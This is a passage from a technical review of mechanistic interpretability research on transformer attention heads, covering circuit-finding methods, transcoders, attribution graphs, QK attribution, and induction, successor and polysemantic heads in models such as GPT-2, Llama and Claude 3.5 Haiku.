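Several methods from 2026 search for circuits without patching. They identify links between the model's parts from its weights, a single run, or the range of outputs a head produces.

The method that Franco and colleagues used for their prompt-specific circuits, ACC++, asks why a head attended to a particular token. Singular value decomposition splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key:

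$$
\text{score}_{t,s}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(x_t\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)
$$

The vectors *x* are sums of what earlier parts wrote, so each combination of an earlier part and a direction is a possible signal. ACC++ ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and removes them from the calculation one after another until the head would no longer attend to that token. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ then applies the same procedure to the attention of the earlier heads, and so on back to the input.

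On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, this gave circuits with an average of 87 parts and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the previous version of the method. Most signals used a single direction. Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe each signal from examples of text where it was strong, then tested whether the description distinguished such examples from random ones. It did for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. When the researchers gave the name task in four languages, the models reused the same parts, but the signals between them often differed, which a list of shared heads would not show.

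*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) also works from a single run but covers MLP layers as well as attention. Its method, UNPACK, divides the credit for a logit among the parts that contributed to it, then divides each part's share among the earlier parts that activated it, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. In GPT-2 Small, UNPACK recovered the three main links of the name circuit, each with the right kind of composition. It also gave the first "John" credit for promoting its own name but gave the second "John" none, a contrast that was absent when all the names were different. The same contrast appeared in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models also detect the repeated name, though not necessarily with the same arrangement of heads.

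Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, need no prompt at all. A head with 64 dimensions can write into only a small part of the residual stream, and a later head's queries, keys and values each read from only a small part. The projection kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap:

$$
\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i
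$$

where the *θᵢ* are the angles between them. If the subspaces have exactly three directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is 3. Unlike the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, it ignores how strongly the weights stretch each direction. In GPT-2 Small, the highest values included links from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query and from previous-token heads to induction heads' keys. The value links were much less informative. The connection from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads, which is central to the name circuit, was not among the 20 strongest.

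Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, starts from how varied a head's outputs are. For many prompts, one collects the head's output vectors into a matrix and calculates its singular values *σᵢ*. The participation ratio is

$$
\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}
$$

A head that always writes in the same direction has a ratio of 1, and one that uses four directions equally has a ratio of 4. Xu adds up how far each head's ratio exceeds 1 during training to find heads whose output keeps depending on the text. Xu then selects the heads that attend in the pattern a task requires, removes them, and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

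With this recipe, Xu found induction circuits of three to six heads in every model tested. The recipe depends heavily on its second step, because in models with around a billion parameters the first step alone mostly picked out general-purpose heads in the earliest layers. A researcher therefore has to know the attention pattern in advance. The evidence from removing heads is also weak for three of the larger models, which had success rates of only 1 to 5 per cent on the induction test before any heads were removed. Xu reports in a companion study that different model families solve the name task with different main attention patterns, which would limit how far the GPT-2 circuit applies to other models.

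The table lists the largest and the most recent models in the studies of these methods.

| Method | Largest model | Most recent model |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small (2019) |
| ACC++ | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 2B (2024) |
| UNPACK | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia (2023) |
| Projection kernel | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (2024) |
| Spectral probe-circuits | OLMoE, 7B parameters with 1B active per token | OLMoE (2024) |

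All of these models are much smaller than Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues still chose the task, grouped the heads and guessed at their functions by hand when they studied that model.

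## Explaining where heads attend in models with MLP layers

The task circuits show which heads pass information to one another, but often not what the information is. For example, Lieberum and colleagues found the heads that pick out the right letter in Chinchilla, but could not fully explain what information those heads use to do so. Token tables answered such questions in attention-only models, but they don't work in a full model because its heads also read the output of the MLP layers. Researchers have therefore tried to describe attention in terms of features.

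### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of features. For a vector *x* it calculates

$$
a=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b
$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *a* has many more entries than *x*, but training penalises active entries, so most of them are zero on any given token. Each nonzero entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

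Sparse autoencoders describe what a vector contains, but not how an MLP layer computed it. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through the layer means accounting for all of them. Their alternative, the transcoder, is a wider layer with few active units that takes the MLP layer's input and approximates its output. One can then follow a feature from one layer to the next without going through the original neurons.

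Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$
\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}
$$

A feature that stays active through ten layers then appears once instead of ten times. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 22 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for a version with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with these features in place of its MLP layers, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They excluded easy prompts,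 on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident.

### Attribution graphs

Because this replacement is too inaccurate to use alone, Ameisen and colleagues corrected it separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they added the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output as an error term. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, and its features affect one another linearly.

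An attribution graph is a map of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$
A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}
$$

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w* adds up all the direct paths between the two, including those through attention heads. If a feature has an activation of 3 and *w* is 0.5, for example, it contributes 1.5 to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain where their contributions come from.

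Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An automatic procedure typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes but loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graphs work well when the MLP layers perform the main step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with features for "capital" promoted "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features in the original model made it answer "Sacramento".

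Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

### What the graphs miss

A graph built with fixed attention patterns shows what the heads moved between positions, but not why they attended where they did. For example, when a prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from features of the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows only that the model copied the name. The earlier account of induction heads in two-layer models explained more, because it included the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

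The same problem can hide the role of a whole word. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this prompt connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials but gives "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend. They could not test this with their interventions, which also held the attention patterns fixed.

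In multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the right letter but not how it found that letter. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), features for "opposite" should help turn small into large, but they seem to do so by changing attention. Lindsey and colleagues called the graph for this prompt a kind of counterexample to their method.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

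*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the gap with a technique called QK attribution. The technique relies on attention scores being bilinear, so writing either of the two residual vectors as a sum splits the score into a matching sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* used this property to expand scores into terms from tokens and the outputs of earlier heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already applied the expansion to sparse autoencoder features, though Kamath and colleagues explored it in more depth.

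They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer. The vectors at the query and key positions are then

$$
x_q=\sum_i a_i f_i+b+\varepsilon_q,\qquad x_k=\sum_j c_j f_j+b+\varepsilon_k
$$

where the *f* are feature directions, *a* and *c* are the activations at the two positions, *b* is the autoencoder's bias and *ε* is whatever it failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out the score gives

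$$
x_q^{\top}W_{QK}x_k=\underbrace{\sum_{i,j}a_ic_j\,f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j}_{\text{feature pairs}}+\underbrace{\sum_i a_i f_i^{\top}W_{QK}b+\sum_j c_j b^{\top}W_{QK}f_j+b^{\top}W_{QK}b}_{\text{bias terms}}+\text{error terms}
$$

The sum is exact if we hold the layer normalisation scale fixed and leave out positional effects that enter inside the head. If the term between the query-side bias and a key feature is large, the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current token is.

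Suppose two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally". The numbers are invented, and activations are in brackets. Each cell is the product of the two features' activations and the strength of the connection between them in the head's weights.

| Query feature | Key: "a name" (3) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
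| "just after Aunt" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |

The four pairs add up to 6.1. If the bias terms add 0.5 and the error terms subtract 0.6, the score is 6.0. The head therefore attends to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is an aunt's name.

Suppose the text also mentions a friend called Tom, whose name gets a score of 3.0. If these are the only two positions, "Sally" receives 95 per cent of the attention. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key at "Sally" lowers its score by 3.4, assuming the bias and error terms stay the same. "Sally" then receives 40 per cent of the attention and "Tom" receives 60 per cent.

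Real positions have many more active features. With 100 features, a bias and an error on each side, the score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. Kamath and colleagues sorted the terms by size and read the labels of the largest ones.

### Which heads carry an edge

A large model has many heads, so the first step in explaining its attention patterns is to find which heads matter for the answer. This is hard to calculate in a graph made with transcoders, because information can pass through several heads on its way from one feature to another. If a model has 32 heads per layer and the features are five layers apart, there are 33⁵ (about 39 million) possible paths, since at each layer the information can pass through any one of the 32 heads or skip the layer.

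Kamath and colleagues avoided this by building graphs from the autoencoders on the residual stream. Each edge connects features in adjacent layers, so it can pass through only one head at a time. The share of an edge that a head *h* carries is its head loading:

$$
L_h=a_s a_t\,\bigl(v_t^{\top}W^h_{OV}v_s\bigr)\,A^h_{t,s}
$$

Here *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ are the directions of the source and target features, *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are their activations, and A is the attention from the target's position to the source's. A head has a high loading if it attends strongly and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The loading is near zero if the OV circuit writes something unrelated, even when the head attends just as strongly.

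The disadvantage is that, unlike with transcoders, effects through MLP layers are not linear, so the edges may describe only a small neighbourhood of one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing the attention layers with trained substitutes, but this gave larger errors.

### "Aunt Sally" and the induction circuit

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the features that promote saying "Sally". According to QK attribution, these heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles.

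Kamath and colleagues tested the second search by changing how strongly the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" entered the keys of these heads. They left the features unchanged everywhere else, including in the heads' OV circuits. Removing the features made the model predict common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally", so it still produced the right kind of word but no longer retrieved the right one. Kamath and colleagues describe the change both as removing the features and as steering them negatively. Negative steering can push a head's attention away from a position, so the test doesn't show how well the search for names in general would work alone.

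Getting this effect required changing between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. When the attention of all other heads was held fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough. The likely reason is self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" if earlier ones stop.

"Sally" came to carry information about an aunt through an earlier group of heads. These heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and turned an "Aunt" feature into one for "the last token was Aunt". They attended to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matched a feature at "Aunt" for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr".

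The two-layer induction circuit is still recognisable here, with its stored previous token, K-composition and copying, but each step now involves a group of heads, and the match depends partly on meaning. According to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the largest pair in a literal copying head should be "current token is X" in the query and "token after X" in the key. Here that would be "Aunt" and "token after Aunt", but these heads also look for names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The original previous-token head attended by position, whereas the earlier heads in this prompt find the title before a name partly by what the words mean.

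Both kinds of match can occur at once in a longer name. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". The query's "Mary" feature matched a key feature for "token after Mary", and the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides matched each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contributed little. A single match could not produce this pattern. Its strength would be one number for the query times one for the key, so the mixed pairs would be large too. This account is also simplified, since Kamath and colleagues found several other matches, including a general tendency to attend to names.

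### Antonyms and multiple choice

The French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* should continue with "grand" (large). Lindsey and colleagues had shown that features for "antonym" affect the answer. When they replaced these with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. The replacement had to be six times as strong as the natural activation, and the graph didn't show how the antonym features acted.

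In the later study, a limited group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Their attention depended on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to output "large" in French and began to predict "petit" and similar words such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results explain how the word "contraire" influences the answer, but not how the heads' OV circuits turn "small" into "large" once the heads attend to it.

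The multiple-choice prompt asked when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that moved the letter B to the end of the prompt attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Terms from the query-side bias raised their attention scores, so these heads tended to attend to correct answers at all times. The scores also included positive terms from a query feature that Luger and colleagues later summarised as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question".

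In the intervention, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some cases also added them to option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer supported the mechanism. The experiment is more specific than removing the heads, because it moves the signal the heads respond to and leaves the options unchanged. Luger and colleagues found that one of these heads also selects other kinds of relevant content in ordinary text.

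How the model computes that 1945 is correct is less clear. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but error nodes hide the details. The study of Chinchilla left a similar gap in its explanation.

### Heads that check a statement

Sometimes the head that carries an edge matters more than the features it connects. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did this.

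In both cases, features at "banana" fed into features at the colour word, which represented a plausible property for yellow and a discordant statement for red. Differences in the inputs from "banana" did not explain this contrast, but different heads carried those inputs in each case. "Concordance" heads attended from a colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and "discordance" heads did so when they did not. Pairing a banana feature with a yellow feature raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing it with a red feature did the opposite.

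To test this, the researchers took the yellow prompt, suppressed a "yellow" feature in the queries of both groups of heads and added a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", where a feature for numbers five apart matched the 5 but not the 6.

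The weights support this account even when no features are used. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. This is consistent with the two-layer models, where positive eigenvalues showed that a head attends to matches.

### Finding a chosen feature without an autoencoder

QK attribution can name only those features that an autoencoder has found. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start instead from a feature the researcher chooses. For each query vector *q*, they collect one key that matches it in this feature and one that does not, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They average the products of queries and keys over many examples and subtract:

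$$
\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,k_{\text{match}}^{\top}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,k_{\text{mismatch}}^{\top}\bigr]
$$

If a feature is either +1 or −1, the product of its values in the query and the key is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a difference of 2. Other features contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. Singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that carry the chosen feature in the queries and keys, and the number of large singular values gives the feature's number of dimensions.

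In small attention heads trained on an artificial task, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough room for all the features. When it did not, the features overlapped and the estimates were wrong.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend to list items of a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' values in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one item to the other. Swapping their values in a random five-dimensional space moved far less. Some attention did not move in the first case, so the heads must also use other information.

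Another test used prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. A head could find the box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. Information about order took up two or three dimensions, and information about identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either kind between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. In one example, the order part of the score also favoured a wrong box, and the identity part favoured a different wrong box. The final attention weights might not have revealed either error.

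This method summarises many prompts and needs no trained autoencoder. But it can only confirm and measure a feature someone has already thought of, whereas QK attribution can find unexpected ones, such as the names of aunts and uncles. Both methods leave part of the score unexplained.

### What an attention score leaves out

How much a head attends to a position depends on that position's score relative to the others. In the example with Sally and Tom, a score of 6.0 gives "Sally" most of the attention only because Tom's score is lower. A complete explanation would therefore also cover why the head did not attend to other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs for every position, including those that lower the score, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determined the attention pattern.

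In models with rotary position encoding, part of the attention score also comes from positional information that is not in the residual stream. If a story mentions Uncle Tom and then Aunt Sally, the head at "Sally" should attend to "Aunt" and not to "Uncle". The feature pair of a first name and a title does not explain this choice, because both words are titles. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

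The explanations also depend on how much the features capture. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for harmful software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Finally, correct explanations of single prompts may not yield a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the largest feature pair was "current token is 1" with "current token is 776", or whichever ending the year had. This suggests that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions for individual years had not shown this limit.

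### Transcoders that compute something else

A transcoder learns to give the same output as an MLP layer, but it may compute that output differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that asks readers to treat its results as preliminary, shows how this can happen. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input, which two units can do exactly:

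$$
|x_i|=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_i)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i)
$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder added a feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once. The penalty on active features favours this shortcut because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

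The two methods agree on the repeated input but differ on nearby inputs. Suppose the shortcut feature has the activation ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes it to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, each of these outputs is 1, which is correct. If *x*₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, all three outputs rise to 1.1, whereas in the original layer only the first does. A graph made from this transcoder would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs.

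Olah trained another transcoder to match these local responses as well as the outputs, and the shortcut disappeared. This fix may not carry over fully to language models. Their neurons represent several features at once, so some of a neuron's local responses are side effects that a transcoder should not copy.

Attention scores are less vulnerable to this problem. QK attribution multiplies features by the model's own weights, so it can't replace the model's calculation of the score with a different one. But it can still describe the score in terms of features the model doesn't use.

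Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a hand-built model that takes two pairs of true-or-false inputs. The first layer computes whether the inputs in each pair differ, and the second computes whether this is true of both pairs. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered these two steps. The cross-layer transcoder gave perfect outputs with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

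The training penalty encourages this, because an already active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights taken together as one vector. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles this length, while using four separate features would make the penalty about four times as large.

The paper also compares separate and cross-layer transcoders on language models. Gemma-2 2B has memorised a common software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". The same happened with an invented licence, which the model could not have memorised. The cross-layer graph had no such features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.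 Nobody knows the model's true method, but the effect of suppressing the features supports the separate transcoders' explanation.

Some readers replied that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and that the hand-built model should have been tested on inputs other than true and false. The researchers answered that two methods can agree on every input and still take different steps, and that a circuit is meant to show the steps.

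Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the same trade-off. On a prompt about capitals, their cross-layer graph was easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, but it hid a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. They therefore treat graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first affected the second. When they changed a feature in both the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

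## What heads do on ordinary text

Most of the heads described so far are named after their role in a single task. A name mover copies names in sentences about Mary and John, and a correct letter head copies letters in multiple-choice questions. Such prompts make up very little of the text a model processes, and the same heads may do something else most of the time, so researchers have also studied them on other tasks and on large samples of ordinary text.

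### Induction heads that match more than tokens

Induction heads are named for their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that show this behaviour but also perform harder tasks.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

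Both scores come from random text. A low copying score means that a head does little to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

On a text repeated in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. Its attention moved back and forth where the word order differed. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the right translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, which would also fit its low copying score.

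The test for the template head used lines that each followed one of four templates, filled with random words and ending in a colon and the template's number. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which has the same template, rather than the label of "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65 per cent of the head's attention from the colons went to the right positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would give about 25 per cent.

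Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They chose the heads for their interesting behaviour, so the examples don't show how many induction heads can do such things, or how often they do. Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might both copy tokens and match meanings. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English is copying. Or the head might copy tokens when it reads their embeddings directly and match meanings when it reads the output of earlier layers.

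Luger and colleagues traced one such head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with HeadVis, a tool they released in May 2026 that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text. In a poem, the head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It also performed ordinary induction on a repeated "I'm". QK attribution showed that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for "line break after an 'ee' sound". The head's OV circuit then copied the line break, so the head is fuzzy only in its QK circuit. In this example, it predicts that the line will end after a rhyme but does not choose the rhyming word. Copying is not enough for translation, because the model must output a different word from the one the head attends to.

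Luger and colleagues measured the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers tended to match more loosely, for example across languages or between antonyms. The score counts only identical tokens, so it misses much of what the middle-layer heads do. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

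### Copying tokens and copying words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models have two sets of heads for copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The paper compares this to reading, where people can either sound out a word or recognise it at once. A patient who had lost the ability to sound out words read "canary" as "parrot".

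To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that take several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The intact prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". The corrupted prompt replaced the first half with other random tokens, so "waxwing" never appeared. They took each head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the intact prompt, patched it into the corrupted one, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens later. A head that raises it probably carries the whole word. To find token heads, they used random tokens instead of multi-token words and measured the change in the probability of the very next token.

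The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token heads tended to attend to the next token to be copied, and concept heads to the last token of the next word, though a few heads did both.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words followed by a matching list to complete. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense. Ablating token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either set of heads can do it. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as different code that does the same thing.

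Concept heads seem to represent meaning independently of language. When Feucht and colleagues moved these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for another word, Llama-2-7B produced the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the word.

The separation was weaker for single-token words and in Pythia-6.9B, where ablating token heads also harmed translation. Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. This could partly reconcile their results with those of Olsson and colleagues, who found literal and abstract copying in the same heads. The experiments used only constructed prompts, so they don't show how much each kind of copying contributes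 to what these heads do on ordinary text.

Two heads that both copy literally can differ in how long a repetition they need. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). On real text where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, the first head had an average induction score of 0.55. When they changed the earlier text so that only one token still matched, the first head's score fell to 0.05, while the other head still scored 0.43.

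Kissane and colleagues also found that the position signal from the name circuit's induction heads mostly encodes whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". This corrected an earlier guess that the signal encodes how many tokens back the name first appeared.

### Heads with several unrelated jobs

Anthropic researchers had previously identified a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to work out the width of a line of text. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues saw it do three things:

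- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the job it was known for.
- It attends between the parts of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776 but, as noted earlier, strongly only up to 1986.

These three jobs accounted for most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at, though they give no percentage. They also checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three jobs. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, since the directions of greatest variation may not be the ones that determine attention. A better test would be to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original.

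A polysemantic head like this one can write the result of each job in a different direction, so later layers can tell the results apart using that head's output alone. Later layers need other neurons to tell apart the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, because it always writes in the same direction.

Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small to see how common such heads are. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined into one vector. Each feature direction therefore has one section per head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its section divided by the sum of all the section lengths. If there were three heads with sections of length 3, 1 and 1, the first head's share would be 60 per cent. For each head, they read texts that activated the ten features in which its share was largest.

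All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different things. They checked one of these heads without the autoencoder. It copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to predict the characters at the end of some web addresses. In both tasks, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

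The 90 per cent figure depends on human judgement about which features are related, and ten features may be too few to reveal a common theme. It also doesn't show how often a head does each of its jobs. A head that does one job almost all the time and another very rarely could still count as polysemantic.

### Successor heads

*Successor Heads*, by Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), estimates how much each job contributes. A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". To find one from the weights, they passed a token through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and checked whether the next item got a higher logit than every other item in its sequence. A head qualifies if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. They found such heads in models of 31 million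 to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large.

In Pythia-1.4B, the successor head relies partly on features for the last digit of an item's position (its position modulo 10). The tokens "2", "32" and "February" all have the feature for 2. When Gould and colleagues replaced the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. They failed for days and letters, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

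To see what the head does elsewhere, they sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and noted where this raised the loss. They sorted these cases with simple rules. For example, a case counted as succession if the correct next token was the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most.

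Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. Some of the rest came from starting acronyms, such as "MTM" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and some from copying earlier tokens or predicting an item beyond the next one in a sequence. Another 28.7 per cent fitted none of these categories. With other methods, the shares changed. When Gould and colleagues replaced the head's output with outputs from other texts, or let later layers react to the head's removal, succession's share fell to between 27 and 33 per cent, and the unexplained share rose to between 35 and 46 per cent.

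The opposite test gave a much clearer result. They collected 64 passages in which the next token was the next number or letter in a list, and in all 64 the successor head raised the right answer's logit more than any other head did. The need for succession in a text is therefore a good predictor that this head will matter, but the head's importance at some point in a text is a much weaker sign that succession is involved.

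### Narrow names for broader jobs

A head named for one task can also have a single function that is broader than that task. Luger and colleagues examined one of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

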